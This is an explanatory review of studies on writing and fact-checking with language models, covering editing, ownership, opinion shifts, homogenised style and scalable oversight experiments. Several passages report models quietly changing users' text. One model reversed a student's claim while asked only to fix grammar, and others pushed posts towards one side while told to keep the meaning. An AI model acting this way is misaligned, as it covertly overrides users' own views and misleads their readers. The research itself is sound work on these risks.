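| Texts by the model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing moved the drafts towards the writer's style, but they stayed closer to the model's. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 0.22 to 0.13.

People varied widely in how much they edited the draft. In one published example, an apology to a friend, the word-level edits amounted to 32% of the draft's length. The writer switched to British spelling and added "to put it mildly" to a line about causing a scene in a restaurant. In another, a set of wedding vows, the edits amounted to 9%, and the style came no closer to the writer's own. Across all the texts, people who changed more characters moved the style further, though the correlation was only 0.32.

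Participants' edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. Participants removed 23% of the long dashes, a well-known sign of AI writing, but rarely removed lesser-known signs, such as the words "exploring" and "guiding". They also corrected facts in about 31% of the texts, although the model had worked from their own notes.

On average, people rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, although the program had measured a gap between the two. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the program's scores (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 people chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft as it was.

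Baumler and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have overlooked features of the model's style, or they may have noticed them and not minded. The program may also measure things that writers don't regard as part of their style, such as typing mistakes. When one participant added two lines containing a typing error and missing spaces after commas, the text's similarity to that person's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. It fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the errors.

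A friend's judgement would be more relevant to a letter of condolence than a program's score. Researchers could show a writer's friends one edited draft and one unaided text, and ask which the writer wrote alone. If the friends could not tell, the remaining difference would matter little to the people who receive such letters. The study did not ask friends to judge the texts, and its participants had no real recipients, so they may have edited less than they would for a real wedding.

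### Editing abstracts by people and by a model

Every draft in that experiment came from a model, so people may have made some of the same edits to any text they hadn't written themselves. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, compared how people edit text written by a model and text written by other people. They had GPT-4o write a new abstract, or summary, for each of 45 computer science papers published at leading conferences in 2024. They then recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, and analysed the results from 297. Some participants received the published abstracts and others GPT-4o's, and half of each group learned which kind they had. Each participant earned $15, and another $15 if reviewers accepted an abstract chosen at random from their three.

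Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing whether the edited version had started from a person's text or a model's. They scored the edited version from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. An edited abstract counted as successful if at least two reviewers gave it more than 50.

| Original abstract | Did editors know the source? | Average edit distance | Accepted |
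|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| By a person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| By GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| By GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors did not know the source, they changed the human abstracts by about 65 characters more than GPT-4o's. They also found GPT-4o's abstracts slightly easier to read, and people edited less when they found a text readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more. They may have recognised weaknesses despite the fluent prose, or had firmer preferences about how an abstract should read.

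Telling editors the source of an abstract reduced their editing by 62 characters for human-written abstracts and by 35 for GPT-4o's. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to rewrite another person's work. But the two reductions differ by only 27 characters, with a standard error of about 40, so disclosure may have had the same effect on both kinds of text.

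The acceptance rates did not differ reliably either. The largest gap, between the two groups that edited GPT-4o's abstracts, had a p-value of 0.081. By the measure used here, people could evidently bring a model's abstract to about the same standard as a published one. Since no reviewer saw GPT-4o's abstracts unedited, we can't tell how much the editing contributed.

The human abstracts received the heaviest editing, even though they had already passed review at competitive conferences. People who are asked to edit, and paid according to the result, will find things to change in a good text. The scoring rule also favoured changes, because a published abstract returned unedited would have been compared with an identical text and would have failed if a reviewer scored the two as equal. This may partly explain why abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted, although the group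 that edited least on average had the highest acceptance rate.

### Less effort and less ownership

Suggestions also reduce the work of writing, but they partly bring back the ownership problem that longer prompts are meant to solve. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email without help, a project proposal with one-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", a version of the same model presented as a coach for style and tone.

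On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Reported workload was about 0.9 points lower for both. People took nearly a third of their text from the model and made fewer edits, but they did not finish noticeably sooner. Calling the model a coach did not prevent the loss of ownership, which makes sense because the model still supplied sentences for people to accept.

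These comparisons mix the effect of the help with the effect of the task, because participants wrote a different kind of document with each kind of help. People may feel less attached to a proposal or a cover letter than to an email even when they write all three alone. The evidence on style matching is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Half the participants supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o extracted five features from it, such as tone and sentence structure, and the program prompted the model to imitate them. Style matching raised ownership by 0.43 points, which offset a little under half of the loss.

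Style matching did not change how much people edited. It raised their sense of ownership without adding work on the text, whereas the gauge on the send button raised it by calling for more work. Writing a longer prompt can also give the model what the employee knows about the customer. A style sample makes the reply sound like her but cannot supply the colleague's promise of a new lid, and she may find it harder to spot a mistake written in her own voice.

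### Whether few edits mean a good draft

In an early experiment with ChatGPT, about two thirds of the people given access said they had submitted its first output unedited. That figure appears in an earlier version of *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, and graders rated the results 18% higher.

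Leaving the draft alone was a reasonable choice on those tasks, since it saved time and the results were better on average than what people wrote without ChatGPT. But the tasks were self-contained, so the participants had little knowledge that the model lacked. In the experiment with letters to a legislator, by contrast, readers rated edited drafts higher than unedited ones.

The number of edits, whether high or low, therefore doesn't reliably show how good a draft was. People made many changes to abstracts that experts had already accepted, and writers were content with personal letters that still resembled the model's style. This matters for any workplace that treats a low number of edits to a model's drafts as a sign of quality.

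Suppose the employee corrects errors in 6% of the drafts she receives. Using the earlier symbols, with $p$ for the chance that a draft contains an error and $c$ for the chance that she catches it, her employer observes only the product:

$$p \times c = 0.06$$

The record of someone's edits can look the same whether she misses few errors or many. If 10% of drafts contain an error and she catches 60% of those errors, she corrects 6% of the drafts and sends 4% with an error. If 50% of drafts contain an error and she catches 12%, she also corrects 6% of the drafts but sends 44% with an error.

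To tell these cases apart, the employer could plant known errors, such as a wrong refund amount, in a random selection of drafts and stop any the employee misses before they reach a customer. If she corrects 30 of 50 planted errors, $c$ is about 0.6 and $p$ is about 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. With a sample of 50, the 95% range for $c$ is roughly 0.46 to 0.74, which puts $p$ between 8% and 13%. If she corrects 6 of the 50, she is missing most mistakes, so a small number of edits would not show that the drafts are accurate.

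This works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. A wrong amount is easier to spot than a missing promise that the model never knew about, so the test would probably make her checking look better than it is. The employer would also have to count error corrections separately from style changes. Otherwise, an employee who replaces "assistance" with "help" in every email would look like a careful checker.

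Time spent on a draft is weaker evidence, but it is easier to collect. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes nearly 40 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after five seconds has not read it all. A minute is long enough to read it carefully, but the person may have spent some of that time on something else. It would be more informative to give staff drafts from a better or a worse model at random, without telling them which. If they were reading carefully, they would correct more errors in the worse drafts. If they corrected equally few in both, the low number of edits would be weak evidence of the quality of either.

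## Whose opinions and whose style end up in the text

An employee who changes little in a draft may send wording and a position she didn't choose. Suppose she types "We may be able to refund you" and asks the program to polish it. If it returns "We'll be happy to refund you", the email contains a promise she had not decided to make. After a month of approving such emails, she may come to believe that every late order deserves a refund, which would be a change in her own opinion. If other shops use the same program, their emails may also become more alike. Each effect can occur without the others, and researchers have used different methods to study them.

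### Essays that avoid taking a side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote alone.

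That is a relative rise. If 30% of the people writing alone stayed neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

The researchers randomised access to the model, but people decided for themselves how much to use it. The researchers classed people as light users if they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their essay and the record of their chat supported this. There were 28 light users, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of the essay, and the other 27 people were heavy users. The researchers set this rule before analysing the results, so they could not have picked a cut-off to suit their conclusion. But people with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

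Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. Suppose again that 30% of people stay neutral when they write alone, and that the model doesn't change anyone's position. Then about 16 or 17 of the 55 would be neutral. About 14 of the heavy users were neutral, so only about 3 of the 28 light users could be neutral, or roughly 10%. If the light users' share were close to 30% instead, the model probably did make essays more neutral.

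Heavy users of a language model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but they were about equally satisfied with the result. They reported just as much difficulty with the writing. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people who wrote alone.

### Corrections that change the argument

A person who writes the essay first and asks a model only for corrections should be more likely to keep their own opinions and style. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

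The researchers compared lists of numbers representing each essay's content before and after revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction. Even the models' minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removed much of the first-person writing.

In one essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison, so it no longer supported the student's conclusion, which the model left in place. A writer checking for typing mistakes could easily miss the change.

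The models had partly conflicting instructions, because the expert comments asked for better claims and evidence as well as better grammar. This conflict doesn't explain the changes, since the models generally changed the essays more without the comments. It is more uncertain how often the models changed an essay's position, because the numerical comparison mixes style with content and the researchers rely on examples to show reversed conclusions. The test still shows that asking a model to correct grammar does not reliably protect the argument.

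Abdulhai and colleagues also studied about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed entirely to a language model. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13, though the paper's abstract describes this gap as a full point. The human reviews contained more comments on clarity, and the AI reviews more on whether others could reproduce the work. Reviewers who break a ban on AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the comparison cannot show what the same reviewers would have written without AI.

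### What the study of social media posts measured

In July 2026, news outlets reported that AI tools push social media posts towards one side of a debate even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The headline of one report, *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026), suggested that the tools change what users think. The research behind it, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), came from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the Oxford Internet Institute. It measured changes in texts but simulated changes in opinions.

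The researchers gave nine models existing texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and asked them to turn an argument into a post or improve a post while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models showed similar patterns.

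The main analysis left out any rewritten post that switched sides, because a user would probably notice and reject it. The results therefore concern how strongly a post takes its side. In the paper's opening example, a person writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and gets back a post that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI".

Some of the measured shift could come from tone. The classifiers compare each text with human posts for and against the same topic. If opponents of feminism tend to write more angrily than supporters, a politer version of an opponent's post could get a higher score while making the same argument. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by adding political viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved as expected. This shows that opinion affects the scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect of tone.

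The opinions that models stated when asked correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, the models stated favourable views but edited posts in the opposite direction. A company that checks its model for slant only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss the slant in its edits.

### What it simulated

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of social influence to estimate how such edits might affect a network of people. In each round, each person's opinion becomes a mixture of their original opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The researchers added an assistant that edits those posts.

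In the simplest version, everyone uses the assistant, everyone holds on to their original opinion equally firmly, and influence within the network is evenly balanced. Let $\lambda$ be the weight people give their original opinion. The assistant moves each post a fraction $1-m$ of the way towards some fixed position. Then

$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{shift from one round of editing}$$

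Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the assistant moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.60. The average post then expresses 0.44, a shift of 0.04. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3 and the average post a weight of 0.7, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. People then write from that position and the assistant edits their posts again, so the average rises to 0.444 after the second round and eventually settles at 0.464. The long-run shift is 0.064, about 1.6 times the effect of editing everybody's posts once. If original opinions had a weight of only 0.1, the long-run shift would be 3.2 times that effect.

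The researchers also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using invented opinions and edits modelled on Gemma 3's. When 60% of users had the assistant, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the effect of one round of editing. This figure depends on how easily other people's posts sway the simulated users. Earlier experiments support the basic model of influence, but nobody in this study read an edited post and then reported an opinion.

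A company's instructions to a model can also slant what it writes. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain other people's posts, and tried it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the position of anti-abortion posts more often than that of pro-choice posts. The difference was no longer statistically detectable when the researchers removed one of X's instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". The feature helps readers rather than writers, but one line in a writing assistant's instructions could have a similar effect.

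### When the writer's opinion moves too

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) started most of the research on writers' own opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made those suggestions either favorable or unfavorable to social media. Unlike the heavy users in the essay study, participants did not choose their group, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the suggestions.

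People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue its side in any given sentence, and their posts differed by half a standard deviation on average. Haste explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still a third of a standard deviation among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

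After the writing task, the researchers asked everyone whether social media was good for society. Among people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. An effect of 0.2 would put the average person with a slanted assistant at about the 58th percentile of people without one.

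The posts therefore moved more than twice as far as the opinions. Anyone who judged a writer's views by such a post would overestimate how much she had changed her mind. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

People who had seen slanted suggestions had also seen more arguments for one side, and those arguments could have persuaded them even if they had written nothing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published a test of this possibility in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, with 2,582 people in total.

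In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who got suggestions ended up on average nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, perhaps because suggestions reappear whenever the writer pauses to think.

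Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, so refusing them does not seem to be enough protection. The size of this shift is less certain than the overall result, because people who refuse every suggestion may have held different views from the start.

The second experiment dealt with that weakness by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and concerned the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. People who received slanted suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's side, while people without them did not.

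### Noticing the slant

Most people did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it said that its suggestions were unbalanced. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced".

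Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people that the assistant was biased, some before writing and others straight afterwards. Neither warning detectably reduced the shift in people's opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Knowing about a bias can weaken persuasion in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT openly tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. People who perceived it as politically biased were harder to persuade. They knew which claim they had to resist, whereas a writer with a slanted assistant sees one reasonable sentence at a time, and a general warning doesn't tell her which arguments are missing. Bhat and colleagues, whose study participants mostly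 accepted ideas they agreed with, compare this kind of influence to how news organisations affect which issues the public considers important by choosing what to cover.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. This is a sensible precaution, but the two experiments did not test it.

### Whether small shifts matter

These assistants, like the one Bhat and colleagues used, were deliberately one-sided, so ordinary products probably have weaker effects. In the 2023 study, 86% of the model's complete sentences supported the side the researchers had chosen.

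The shifts may also fade. Jakesch and colleagues call the shifts they found "likely transient", and Dolan notes that the later experiments measured only short-term effects. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites research in which attempts to change people's implicit biases worked briefly at best, while weaker beliefs were easier to change. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Views on the death penalty tend to be firmer, and opinions did move in the experiment that included it, but the researchers would need to ask participants again a month later to find out whether the change lasted.

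Small shifts could matter because millions of people may use the same model. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can decide an election. But a survey answer given shortly after writing is very different from a vote, and no participant's vote was at stake. A small effect also may not add up with daily use, because people might get used to an assistant or learn to ignore it.

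The effect on the text can outlast the effect on the writer's opinion. Someone who returns to her old opinion by the following week has still published the post, and other people may read it as her view.

### When many writers' texts grow alike

A model with no political slant could still make people's writing more uniform, as it did with the students' stories in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied this with over 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. A lower variance means that fewer texts are unusually simple or elaborate.

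The researchers used most of the texts to track changes over time. These were stories from Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, starting in 2018. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the variance fell more steeply in all three collections than its earlier trend predicted, though it had already been falling for abstracts.

These trends cannot show that language models were the cause, because other things changed in the same years. The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for stories and abstracts, but not for news. The result for stories is fragile because the calculation fits about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data.

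The rewriting tests give much better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. The table shows how the variance changed under two of the instructions.

| Model and instruction | Stories | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% | −21% |
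| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −24% | −18% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −50% | −29% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | −24% | +23% |

The smallest change for stories and the one increase could be due to chance. Sourati and colleagues give the range of statistically significant reductions as 21% to 50%, although Gemini's 18% falls just outside it. These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because they measure variance, which uses squared distances. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the scores, fell by about 11% to 29%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and writers had no chance to reject their changes.

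Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewritten texts kept their core meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. This seems to contradict the study of student essays, but both results can be true. A single reversed comparison hardly affects a score for a whole text. Small changes to many essays can also share a direction. The two teams used different models and instructions as well, so the essays may simply have changed more.

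### Whose style it is

The shared style resembles some people's writing more than others'. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess facts about authors from their texts, then tested the programs on rewritten versions. The guesses became less accurate, though usually still better than chance. The programs also more often took authors to be older, male and Democratic, including when the author was a Republican. Similarly, *When Stereotypes GTG* cites an experiment in which writing with AI led Indian authors to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised ways.

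Some writers may want to lose those signals. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an author's traits could reduce discrimination and surveillance. Someone writing in a second language, like the researcher in Fourie's example, could also benefit if readers focus on her argument instead of judging her grammar. In the reply about the kettle, the customer probably expects a conventional apology.

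This objection is reasonable, but the rewriting tests measured computer programs' guesses, not how employers or customers treated the writers. The objection also applies more to style than to opinions, because a writer who wants standard English has not asked for a different argument. Rewriting may also benefit some people and disadvantage others. A polished cover letter may help one applicant, while an employer who receives two hundred similar letters learns less about each applicant.

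## Experiments on answering questions and checking answers with a model

Many replies people send contain claims that are right or wrong. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks whether the law entitles her to a refund for late delivery. The employee can answer from memory, copy a model's answer, or get the model's answer and check it. Experimenters have compared these approaches using questions with known answers.

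### Why safety researchers study people questioning a model

Several of these experiments come from research on *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward both.

Researchers want to test remedies while experts can still mark the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task at which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the answers only at the end. For example,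 people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians would then check it.

### An early success on exam questions and stories

Bowman's team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, began with the simplest method, letting people chat freely with a model. The model was an Anthropic assistant from 2022, much smaller and weaker than today's. Instead of consulting experts, the team used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

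| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, direct question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The best prompting method had the model generate step-by-step reasoning 20 times and used the version with the highest automatic rating. People working with the model still beat this method by about 10 points, an example of complementarity.

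Participants described what had worked for them. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the chat between questions to see whether the model's answers were consistent. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

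The results come from only eight people, four for each set of questions. The researchers had hired ten, but left out one from each group who scored high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them, but both did better alone than the remaining participants did with the model.

Participants also became more confident than their results justified. On MMLU, help from the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%.

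### Whether the conversation did the work

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such pattern on QuALITY.

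Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People who do this can score higher than either they or the model would alone, even if they have no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

A rough calculation shows that it could account for the whole result. Suppose participants know a share $k$ of the answers for certain and guess among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they need

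$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy will be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%.

For QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, nearly five points below the actual result. Conversation may have raised the result, since people could check the model's quotations against the story.

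The calculation probably gives the simple strategy too much credit. It assumes that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the ones they can, but some questions are hard for both. The message counts are also weak evidence, because people send more messages and give more wrong answers on hard questions, whatever strategy they use. But if the explanation is even partly right, people's advantage will shrink as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

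### When people know little about the subject

Recchia's team then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

The chat used a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before the experiment, the researchers put every question directly to the model. They then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not, so the model's accuracy was 75% by design. One passage of the paper attributes this figure to GPT-4, but the appendix attributes it to GPT-3.5. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

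Participants first estimated the probability of each answer without help. They could then type their own prompts to the model or press a button that sent the original question as a suggested prompt. The instructions included the tips from Bowman's participants, such as restarting the chat and looking for inconsistencies. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and then gave a final estimate.

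Participants' accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71 (95% range 0.68 to 0.74), still below the model's 0.75. On average, they would probably have done slightly better by pressing the button once and copying the model's answer.

The participants gave 768 answers. They reached the right answer on 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. By the joint-accuracy formula given earlier, they needed to correct about 54% of the model's errors to make up for the right answers they lost.

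The 72 corrections show how people can catch a model's mistakes. In 40 cases, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together information from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer, although it had given the wrong one before the experiment. Most of the remaining 12 were lucky guesses or slips.

### Reading an argument for each answer

Before they started chatting, half of the participants also read two arguments, one for each possible answer. A model had generated both, which the paper again identifies as GPT-4 in one place and ChatGPT 3.5 in another. The participants who read the arguments scored 0.73 and the others 0.69, a difference that could be due to chance.

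When the model's original answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than people who had not. The researchers detected no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, the argument for the other side may have given them a reason for doubt that they would not have thought of themselves. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

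The arguments made their readers' probability estimates less accurate overall. People who did not see the arguments trusted the model more, which tends to help when the model is right three times out of four.

Offering a bonus made no detectable difference. The researchers told half of the participants that they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning it. Nobody earned the bonus, but one participant came close, with long conversations that raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on similar questions from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think the long conversations helped by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer.

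### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

In their second experiment, Recchia's team allowed more time for checking than the earlier seven minutes with a chatbot. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions to answer over several weeks, on the same kinds of subject, including surgery. For each question, participants read an answer with reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were told not to use any other AI. The answers they read were again right 75% of the time.

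Half of the participants also got hints, which were research questions that GPT-4 had generated for checking its own answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the first hint was about the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, hints and online research | 73% |
| Online research without AI | 73% |

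People spent roughly 16 hours each on research but did not improve on GPT-4's answers, and the hints did not help. In the first batch of 67 people, those with hints scored two points lower than those without. In the second batch of 39, who earned $15 for every right answer, the two groups' scores did not detectably differ. Experts thought only about 40% of the hints were likely to help a non-expert, so better hints might work.

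People moved towards GPT-4's answer when they read it, and doing their own research then made them more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suspect people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims that came with it. Suppose the model quotes a consumer law accurately but wrongly concludes that the customer is not owed a refund for the kettle. The employee looks up the law, finds that the quotation is correct, and becomes more confident in the conclusion.

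Another explanation is that the questions themselves were misleading. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on the questions where a quick search also leads to the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by having some people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer and checking whether they also become more confident in the wrong option.

The experiment included ten people who worked without AI, but they were too few to settle this, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Those 106 people's scores were much closer together, as one would expect if most of them usually accepted GPT-4's answers.

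The researchers also trained a later model, GPT-4o (2024), on records of the two best performers' research, but this did not make its answers more accurate than when it was simply asked the question.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A model's answer usually combines information with a conclusion, and the conclusion may be the part that misleads people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by showing people different parts of a model's output. People had to decide whether a sentence from a reply by Google's Gemini was accurate.

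The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) to check such sentences in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

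On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time. A single person was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people gives an overall accuracy of

$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3\%$$

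This is complementarity even though no person saw the model's work. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

They then tested whether the model could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. One group worked alone, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the model's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual people in three of the ten groups.

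| What people saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row, since the model was right on 60.5% of the sentences.)

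Showing people the evidence alone raised their accuracy by eight points when the model's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the verdict was right, but lowered it by about 16 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so people who saw the reasoning and verdict did not do reliably better overall than people with no help.

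Quotations can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. If the program shows the employee only the relevant paragraph of the returns policy, she has to decide for herself what it means for a kettle returned late, but she can skip that step if the program adds "No refund due".

Showing the model's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. When the model's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a confidence score were less accurate than people without help, even though the scores for those sentences were low. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the full output either.

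One group in Jain's study saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They did no better or worse than people without help, whether the model was right or wrong. In Recchia's study, however, opposing arguments helped people when the model was wrong. The results may differ because this group in Jain's study had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

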